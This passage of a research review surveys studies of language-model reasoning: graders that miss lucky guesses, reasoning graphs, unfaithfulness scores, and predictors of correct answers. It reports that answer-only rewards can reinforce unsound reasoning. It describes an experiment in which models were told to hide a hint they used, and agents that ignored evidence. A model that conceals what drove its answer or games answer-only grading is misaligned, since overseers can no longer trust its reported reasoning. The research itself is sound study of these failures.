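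The responses came from a mix of open and commercial reasoning models that the paper doesn't name, so the rates can't be tied to any particular model.

### Can automatic graders spot a lucky guess?

Wang and colleagues also report how often eight graders judged the lucky guesses correctly:

| Grader | Accuracy on all responses | Accuracy on lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier | 73.3% | 4.7% |
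| Tencent-Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 70.9% | 8.9% |
| SCI-Verifier | 74.3% | 9.1% |
| xVerify | 72.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 45.9% |

Flipping a coin would give 50% on the lucky guesses. The first four graders are specialised models built mainly to compare final answers, so they accept most right answers regardless of the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but half of its errors were on lucky guesses, which make up only a sixth of the responses. Its result is lower than it would be on a random sample because the team chose responses on which the model was inconsistent.

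Stronger models were more accurate overall, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 88.6% and GPT-5.2 in thinking mode at 88.0%. The paper doesn't report their accuracy on lucky guesses. Gemini made about 290 errors in total, so it must have judged at least 32% of the 429 lucky guesses correctly, and its accuracy on them may be much higher.

Graders that miss lucky guesses can cause problems in training, because rewarding a model for every right answer also rewards the bad reasoning behind some of them. Wang and colleagues trained two models with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. When the reward also required a sound derivation, the larger model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 43.2% to 47.1%, although its score on one of them fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. These benchmarks score only answers, so the results don't show whether lucky guesses became rarer.

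When Pham and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only for its answers, its score on the Grounding questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but its share of supported steps fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. When they also rewarded supported steps, that share rose to 74.6% and the answer score to 40.1. With answer rewards alone, the share of supported steps fell less in an 8-billion-parameter model and didn't fall in a 4-billion-parameter one. So rewarding answers alone can make reasoning worse, but doesn't always. Other models judged the steps, so the exact percentages depend on those judges.

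### Does agreement between solutions make the steps more reliable?

If a model solves a problem several times, one might hope that valid steps will recur and invalid ones won't. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, built a method called CRAFT on this idea:

1. A model writes five solutions to the same problem.
2. A program removes steps that share unusually few words with the rest.
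3. The model turns each solution into a graph, and the program merges the five graphs and drops edges with little support.
4. The model writes a new solution that follows the merged graph in topological order.

The merged graph comes entirely from the model's own attempts, so it is not a reference graph. The team used annotated proofs only to check how well models extract edges.

With GPT-5.4 nano, CRAFT raised accuracy from 84.6% to 96.2% on ProofWriter and from 44.1% to 63.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems. But agreement between solutions may explain little of the gain, because starting from only one solution instead of five changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points in six of eight comparisons. In one ProofWriter test, accuracy was slightly higher with one solution (97.8%) than with five (97.2%).

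Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the new steps are valid. Ling and colleagues report that the new solutions were better on four quality measures, but these cover fluency, grammar, resemblance to the problem text and contradictions with it. A solution can do well on all four and still contain a step that doesn't follow. They acknowledge that CRAFT can reinforce an error that most of the solutions share. If a model misread 48 as 40 in all five attempts at the clips problem, the merged graph would contain 40.

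Despite its title, the paper doesn't report how often right answers had wrong steps. It does test whether models reason badly because they are unsure of the answer. The team gave four models the right answer and asked them to find the faulty steps in maths solutions. This made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the models wrote their own solutions to GSM8K problems, knowing the answer slightly lowered the quality scores.

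Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws come from the structure of the reasoning, not from uncertainty about the answer. The evidence for this is weak, because a grader can know that the answer is 72 without knowing which line of a solution is wrong. This experiment also used fairly small models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 nano), and the main test of CRAFT used only the Gemini model and GPT-5.4 nano.

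### Right results in scientific work

The same problem can arise when a model does research instead of answering a question. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran simulations, planned chemical syntheses and identified unknown substances, among other tasks. The study covers more than 25,000 runs with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

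Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned a sample of the traces into graphs whose nodes are hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence, judgements, changes of belief and commitments to a hypothesis. The edges show, for example, that a test concerns a hypothesis or that a result contradicts it. On 25 traces, the model's labels matched human labels 95.7% of the time. The team looked for general patterns in the graphs, such as a hypothesis with no test attached. No task had a reference graph to compare against.

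In 68% of the traces, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered. They made untested claims in 53% and never changed a belief in 71%. The published figures don't separate successful runs from failed ones, so we can't calculate the survival rate or the hidden-flaw rate from them.

These patterns also differ from invalid steps. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it, and one that gets an expected result may reasonably move on without comment. The agents ignored evidence most often on tasks with a well-defined procedure (82% of traces), which were also the tasks they did best on. They ignored it in 60% of traces on tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses. Ignoring evidence may therefore do little harm when the procedure is known.

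Ríos-García and colleagues also repeated the tasks. When the task was to identify molecules from spectra or to identify ions in solution, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts. Repetition helps check for luck, because accidental success is unlikely to keep recurring. But a failed repeat doesn't prove that the first success was accidental, since a sound method can also be hard to carry out reliably.

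### How a right answer survives a flawed step

Sometimes the answer doesn't need the flawed step. For example, a model can claim that 48 is a perfect square and still solve the clips problem correctly. Liu, Zhang and Lei removed every step with no path to the answer and had the models produce the answer again. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. They didn't check whether the removed steps were valid, but the result suggests that errors confined to such steps would usually have little effect on accuracy.

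Errors can also cancel, as when a model halves 48 to get 22 and then adds 48 and 22 to get 72. In the related circle problem, a wrong formula happens to give the right number, but with a radius of 3 it would give $6\pi$ instead of $9\pi$. Changing the numbers in a problem is therefore a simple way to expose such coincidences.

A model may also correct itself. In an example from GRACE, a principle says that selling an item you know to be defective, while telling the buyer it is sound, is fraud. A man sells a bicycle with bad brakes, knowing very little about its condition. In its first step, Qwen3-8B accepts that this is fraud. In the next, it points out that the man may not have known about the brakes, and it then chooses the right answer. It never withdraws the first step, so the solution still contains the error. (The question asks for the flaw in an argument, which is a type that the team's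 filter should have removed.)

A model can correct an error without saying so. For example, it might write that half of 48 is 22 and then continue with 48 + 24 = 72. A reasoning graph is useful here because it shows that no earlier step produced the 24.

Having few possible answers also makes it easier to be right after an invalid step. ReClor and LogiQA questions have four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The survival rate on these questions is much higher, at 47.3%, so guessing can't fully explain it. But a model with one invalid step may still have correctly ruled out some of the options. The Wikipedia questions don't list options, but some compare two things, which leaves only two likely answers.

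Finally, the model may have worked out or remembered the answer without relying on the steps it wrote. Reading the text isn't enough to detect this, so testing for it requires removing parts of the text and seeing how the model's predictions change.

### Does the model use the steps it writes?

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Liu, Zhang and Lei compare these probabilities for each step, and for the final answer, under three conditions:

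1. The model sees the question and everything it wrote before the step.
2. It sees the question and only the step's premises.
3. It sees only the question.

In each condition, the model's input also includes the part of the step before the token. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, identifies the premises from the written solution, so the method needs no reference graph.

Let $D_1$ be the difference between the probabilities in conditions 1 and 2, and $D_2$ the difference between those in conditions 2 and 3, each added up over the tokens. (The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.) $D_1$ shows how much the model relies on earlier text other than the premises, and $D_2$ shows how much it relies on the premises themselves. The unfaithfulness score is

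$$\frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}.$$

In the clips problem, the final answer depends on the line "48 + 24 = 72". If the model predicts 72 just as confidently when given only the question and that line as when given the whole solution, $D_1$ and the score are both zero. If the other lines change its prediction, the score is higher.

The score is less useful for detecting a memorised answer. A model that has memorised the answer 72 will predict it in all three conditions, so $D_1$ and $D_2$ will both be close to zero and their ratio could be almost anything. A low $D_2$ is a better sign that the model didn't need the written steps.

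To test the score, the team gave models a hint and told them not to mention it. The hint was the model's own earlier answer, with a note that an expert considered it correct. For Qwen3-30B, the answer's unfaithfulness score rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, from 2.9% to 6.2% on Omni-MATH-2, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on 2WikiMHQA. The increases were expected, but the scores stayed low even though the model had been given the answer.

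The unfaithfulness score had no consistent link with whether an answer was right, so neither reliably predicts the other. For Qwen3-30B, right answers tended to have slightly higher scores than wrong ones on the two maths datasets, and lower scores on 2WikiMHQA.

$D_2$ gave a clearer result. Qwen3-30B relied less on the written premises for right answers than for wrong ones on all three datasets. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher $D_2$ than a randomly chosen right one about 76% of the time on MATH, 63% on Omni-MATH-2 and 71% on 2WikiMHQA. You would expect this if the model could often predict the right answer from the question alone.

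The model may still have used its steps when it got the answer right. Right answers are more common on easy questions, where a model may be able to guess the answer early and still derive it properly. Also, a wrong answer often comes from a particular slip, so it would be hard to predict without the line that contains the slip. The effect was weaker in the other four models, and almost absent in some tests.

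All five were open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The method needs the probability of every possible next token, which commercial services generally don't provide, so outsiders can't easily apply it to the strongest models. Liu, Zhang and Lei didn't label steps as valid or invalid. Researchers would need both validity labels and next-token probabilities for the same solutions to find out how many right answers with flawed steps came from somewhere other than the written reasoning.

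## How are long traces with dead ends and corrections scored?

A reference graph records one finished derivation, but a reasoning model's trace also contains plans, abandoned attempts, repeated claims, checks and corrections, and it can be a hundred times longer. STREET's graphs for GSM8K average between four and five steps. *ReasoningFlow* divided QwQ-32B's traces on AIME problems into single-statement nodes and found an average of 456 per trace.

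Here is a short invented trace for the clips problem:

| Line | Text | Role | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In May she sold 48 × 2 = 96 clips | invalid step | no |
| 2 | Altogether she sold 48 + 96 = 144 | valid step from a false premise | no |
| 3 | Wait, the question says half as many | correction | no, it repeats the question |
| 4 | In May she sold 48/2 = 24 | valid step | yes |
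| 5 | Altogether she sold 48 + 24 = 72 | valid step | yes |
| 6 | Check: 1.5 × 48 is also 72 | check | no |
| 7 | The answer is 72 | answer | |

The model withdraws lines 1 and 2, and the remaining derivation is sound. Suppose a second model writes only those two lines and answers 144. Both traces get the same first-error label, and both score zero if every step must pass, even though only the second model's answer depends on the error.

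Comparing the first trace with the reference graph doesn't work well either. The extra lines add four nodes and about ten edges, which lowers STREET's graph similarity to about 0.5, below the 0.85 for the solution with two false calculations that cancel out.

A scorer can exclude dead ends by ignoring every line that has no path to the answer, but only if the edges stand for premises. Line 3 responds to line 1 and prompts line 4, so an extractor might draw the edges 1→3 and 3→4. The withdrawn error would then have a path to the answer. To avoid this, the scorer has to distinguish between the kinds of link that edges represent.

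### Labelling plans, doubts and corrections

*ReasoningFlow* has eight types of node for the model's text. A node can be a piece of reasoning, a fact from general knowledge, a restatement, an assumption, an example, a plan, a reflection on earlier text, or a conclusion that proposes an answer. The user's text has a separate label. There are 14 types of edge:

| Purpose | Edge types |
|---|---|
| Show where a statement comes from | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify |
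| Show what prompted a plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack |
| Show the model's opinion of earlier text | positive, negative, uncertain |
| Show agreement or conflict between statements | support, attack |

In the clips trace, line 4 would have "infer" edges from the facts in the question and an "attack" edge from line 1, which it corrects. A scorer could follow the "infer" edges and ignore the "attack" edge.

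The first version of *ReasoningFlow*, from 2025, had 30 traces that its authors annotated by hand, without a measure of agreement. For the 2026 version, four authors annotated 31 traces from an early QwQ model, with two people working independently on each trace. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89 for node types and 0.92 for edges. This agreement is very high, but the annotators had helped design the scheme and all worked from the same division into nodes. Outsiders who had to divide the text themselves would probably agree less.

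### What happened to the errors

The team then had language models annotate 1,260 traces from five models. For the maths and science problems, another model judged whether each piece of reasoning was correct, given the nodes up to two edges before it. In the traces of the three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B), the errors divided up like this:

- 79.6% had no path to any answer.
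- 6.0% led to a right answer.
- 14.4% led to a wrong answer.

The paper calls the last group "faithful" errors, which is yet another meaning of that word.

These percentages are unweighted averages over six combinations of model and benchmark. Pooling all the errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%, but about 95% of those errors come from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. All of these percentages are shares of errors, not solutions, and a single fatal error makes a derivation unsound even if the trace's 20 other errors are harmless.

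Human checks give some support to the main finding. Of 153 errors that the judge flagged, people considered 61% clear errors, 19% partial errors and 20% not errors. They also looked at 30 errors that had no path to an answer. The model had abandoned the approach in 12 cases, corrected the error in ten, and rejected the assumption behind it in three. Two were irrelevant facts, and the annotation had missed an edge in the other three.

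How often errors led to right rather than wrong answers is much less certain. With GPT-5.1 as the annotator, the share of errors in DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces that were unused hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share that led to a right answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share that led to a wrong one fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. Among errors that reached an answer, the proportion that led to a right one therefore rose from about a third to almost nine-tenths.

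Unused errors are not peculiar to reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't one, had 90.0% unused errors on AIME but only 28.9% on GPQA.

### A correction doesn't prove an error

Models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a complete answer about six times. When a model explicitly replaced a step, the judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. Corrections thus helped on average, but models often replaced steps that were already right.

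A model's expressions of doubt are also a poor substitute for checking its steps. Steps that a model described approvingly were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for those it described negatively. A scorer that treated every doubted step as an error would be wrong about almost half of them.

False assumptions also need separate treatment, because a proof by contradiction deliberately starts from one. Plans and reflections are neither valid nor invalid, but a scorer that treats every line as a reasoning step may still mark them wrong. *ReasoningFlow* tested a step scorer built for ordinary maths solutions, and between 24% and 51% of the errors the scorer reported were plans or reflections.

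### Checking claims in logic puzzles

In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used puzzles so that a program, rather than another language model, could check the claims. Their benchmark has 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, but the graph analysis covers only the Tents puzzles, in grids from 4×4 to 7×7. In Tents, the player puts a tent next to each tree so that no two tents touch and each row and column has the number of tents shown beside the grid.

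If a tree has only two free neighbouring squares and one is in a column with no tents, the tent must go in the other. In the graph, that conclusion is a node with edges from the claims about the free squares and the column.

GPT-5.2 extracted the claims from traces of three open models, and the smaller GPT-5-mini identified the edges. The program then compared each claim with the clues or the solved puzzle, except for claims about the partly solved grid. A trial tent placement didn't count as an error if the trace stated the contradiction it led to.

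This establishes whether a claim is true but not whether it follows from its premises, so a guess that a tent goes in a certain square passes if the tent does go there. The program can't check the edges either. When people examined 200 inferences that GPT-5-mini had extracted, 75.5% had exactly the right premises, and most of the rest were missing one premise.

For solved puzzles, Berdoz and colleagues isolate a solution subgraph. It contains the claims that state the solution, at their first appearance, and all their ancestors. In 35 traces that reached a correct solution, the subgraph contained 43% of the claims on average. The other 57% included checks, dead ends and true but unnecessary observations.

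### The efficiency measure

The same team also defines a score called reasoning-flow efficiency, written $\eta$. It uses the whole graph, including the parts outside the solution subgraph:

1. Divide one unit of flow equally among the claims that have no premises.
2. Let each claim pass on its flow in equal parts along its outgoing edges. Flow leaves the graph at claims with no outgoing edges.
3. Divide the flow through each claim $v$ by the sum over all claims to get its share, $q_v$.
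4. Calculate the entropy, which is higher when the flow is more evenly spread:

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v.$$

If the graph has $|V|$ claims and it takes $|C^*|$ claims to state the solution, then

$$\eta = \frac{\log |V| - H}{\log |V| - \log |C^*|}.$$

The score is 0 if every claim carries the same flow, and 1 if the flow is as concentrated as an equal split among only $|C^*|$ claims.

In slides about the paper, Berdoz and colleagues show two traces in which Qwen3 235B correctly solved the same Tents puzzle. One scored 0.059 and the other 0.362. If both graphs had 200 claims and stating the solution took 20, the flow in the first would be as spread out as if about 175 claims shared it equally, compared with about 87 in the second. The first trace was less direct, but the scores don't show which trace had more valid steps.

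A low score does not always mean wasted effort. In a straight chain, where each claim leads only to the next, every claim carries the same flow, so $\eta$ is 0 even though the derivation needs every step. The clips graph from STREET also has no wasted steps, but it would score only 0.061. Adding the useless remark that 48 is even, with an edge from statement 1, would raise the score to 0.076, because the remark makes the graph larger but carries little flow. The measure therefore does not always penalise unused claims, contrary to what the paper says.

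On actual puzzles, the measure behaves more as intended. Across 85 solved Tents puzzles, it correlated at 0.55 with the size of the solution subgraph relative to the whole graph, at 0.33 with the share of true claims, and hardly at all with the length of the trace. Ten traces with wrong solutions averaged 0.055, compared with 0.127 for similar traces with right ones. The right solution that scored 0.059 was therefore close to the average for wrong solutions.

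The absolute values also depend heavily on how the team makes the graph. When the team extracted graphs repeatedly from one trace per model, the averages were between 0.82 and 0.95. Leaving out the claims that a program had copied from the final solution lowered the averages to about 0.15. The paper reports that $\eta$ varies by only 1.9% between six extractors, but the paper's averages for the Qwen trace range from 0.15 to 0.29.

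### Predicting right answers from abandoned steps

Other researchers use extracted graphs to predict whether a trace ends in a right answer. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, do this with a single number, the failed-step fraction:

$$\text{failed-step fraction} = \frac{\text{number of nodes in abandoned attempts}}{\text{number of all nodes}}.$$

"Failed" here means abandoned, not invalid. If lines 1 and 2 of the clips trace count as abandoned, the trace's failed fraction is 2/7, or about 0.29.

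The team collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 maths questions and 198 science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew the graphs and marked the abandoned nodes. The team compared traces for the same question so that differences in difficulty couldn't distort the result. For all ten models in both subjects, traces with a lower fraction of abandoned nodes were more often correct. Trace length and the share of text spent reviewing earlier work predicted correctness less consistently.

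The fraction also helped choose between solutions. On AIME 2025, each model wrote 64 solutions per problem, and picking the one with the lowest fraction was about 5 to 13 points more accurate than picking at random.

To test whether failed attempts lower accuracy, Feng and colleagues took 240 traces with wrong answers, cut each one off after a failed attempt, and had the model continue with and without that attempt in the trace. Removing the last failed attempt raised the share of correct answers from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

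These traces had all gone wrong, so removing almost any late passage might have helped. A better test would also have removed successful passages of the same length. But the result still suggests that an abandoned attempt can influence what a model writes later, even if no later step uses it as a premise.

*ReasoningFlow* measured how much hiding one step changed a model's predictions for a later step. These measurements matched the annotated edges no better than linking each step to the ones just before it. This also suggests that an error with no path to the answer may still have affected the model.

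### Predicting right answers with trained networks

Two studies from 2026 train a neural network on the graphs instead of choosing one number in advance. For *LCoT-GV*, Jaulmes and Alam (2026) collected 8,000 traces from three open models, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. They created the edges with a small model that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, which avoids repeated calls to a large language model. The network takes as input the edges and a numerical representation of each step's meaning. Its only training labels are whether each trace's answer is right or wrong.

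The baselines were a predictor that uses only length and LCoT2Tree, an earlier method that arranges each trace as a tree. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the two models for which the paper gives all three results:

| Source of questions | Length only | LCoT2Tree | LCoT-GV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 75.0 | 79.2 | 70.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 64.6 | 69.5 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 79.9 | 81.1 | 88.8 |
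| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 59.0 | 72.5 | 68.9 |

LCoT-GV did best on science and programming, but on MATH it did worse than length alone. The paper reports an average lead of 1.9 points over LCoT2Tree, but the figures in the table give 1.0. Most of the useful information came from the text. When Jaulmes and Alam replaced the representations of meaning with facts about each node's position and connections, average accuracy fell to between 53% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

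The study from November 2026, *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, found more information in the structure. Its network sees each node's position and connections, and the type and strength of each edge, but none of the text. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on GPQA:

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | LCoT2Tree | Graph without text |
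|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

The network's gains over the tree were modest, at 1.8 to 2.5 points, but it still helped choose between solutions. When it picked one of five solutions to each MMLU-Pro question, its choice was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for an average solution and 68.3% for a perfect chooser.

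The two studies reach different conclusions about how much can be learned from structure alone, but they build their graphs differently and use different node features. A trace's structure depends partly on the extraction method, so neither result settles how much information the structure contains.

### Why a good predictor can miss invalid steps

The November study also trained a network on the same kind of graph to find steps with internal errors, such as incorrect calculations or unsupported claims. The network correctly labelled only 7.9% of the erroneous steps and 7.0% of the partly erroneous ones. A graph can therefore help to predict the answer but be of little use for finding the wrong steps.

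This makes sense because a false calculation can have the same connections as a correct one. The clips solution whose two errors cancel has the same edges as the reference solution. Its failed-step fraction is 0, which is a better score than the 0.29 given to the trace that corrected its mistake and reached 72 by valid steps.

The training labels add to the problem because they count a lucky guess as a success, so even a perfect predictor of right answers would accept it. The November study describes traces that reached the right answer by eliminating options in a way close to guessing.

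*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids those labels by training a scorer only on traces with right answers. The scorer learns from 103,000 pairs in which another language model preferred one trace to the other. Using it to choose the best of 16 solutions raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 44.7% to 64.0%. But the preferences also depend on how concise and well organised the reasoning is, so a valid trace with detours can score lower than a neater one with a gap in its reasoning.

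### Which part of the trace counts

The methods also differ in how much of the model's text they score, so a dead end can affect one score and not another:

| Method | Part scored | Effect of an abandoned error |
|---|---|---|
| *ReasoningFlow* | whole trace, with errors sorted by whether they lead to an answer | counts as unused |
| Efficiency $\eta$ | whole graph | changes the flow, but a refuted trial doesn't count as a false claim |
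| Failed-step fraction | thinking before the final write-up | makes the score worse, as would an abandoned valid step |
| LCoT-GV | whole trace | depends on what the network has learned |
| November 2026 study | whole trace, with repeated steps merged | depends on what the network has learned |
| Zhang and colleagues | whole thinking trace for structure, main path to the answer for step quality | affects structure, but not step quality if it is off the main path |
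| *DAG-Math* | final write-up | none, unless the write-up includes it |

To judge whether an answer has a sound derivation, a scorer should check the answer and the steps it depends on, traced back through premise edges. To measure how often a model makes mistakes, the scorer should also include abandoned steps. Scoring only the write-up suits a reader who will see nothing else, but the scorer then can't tell whether the model had already guessed the answer while thinking.
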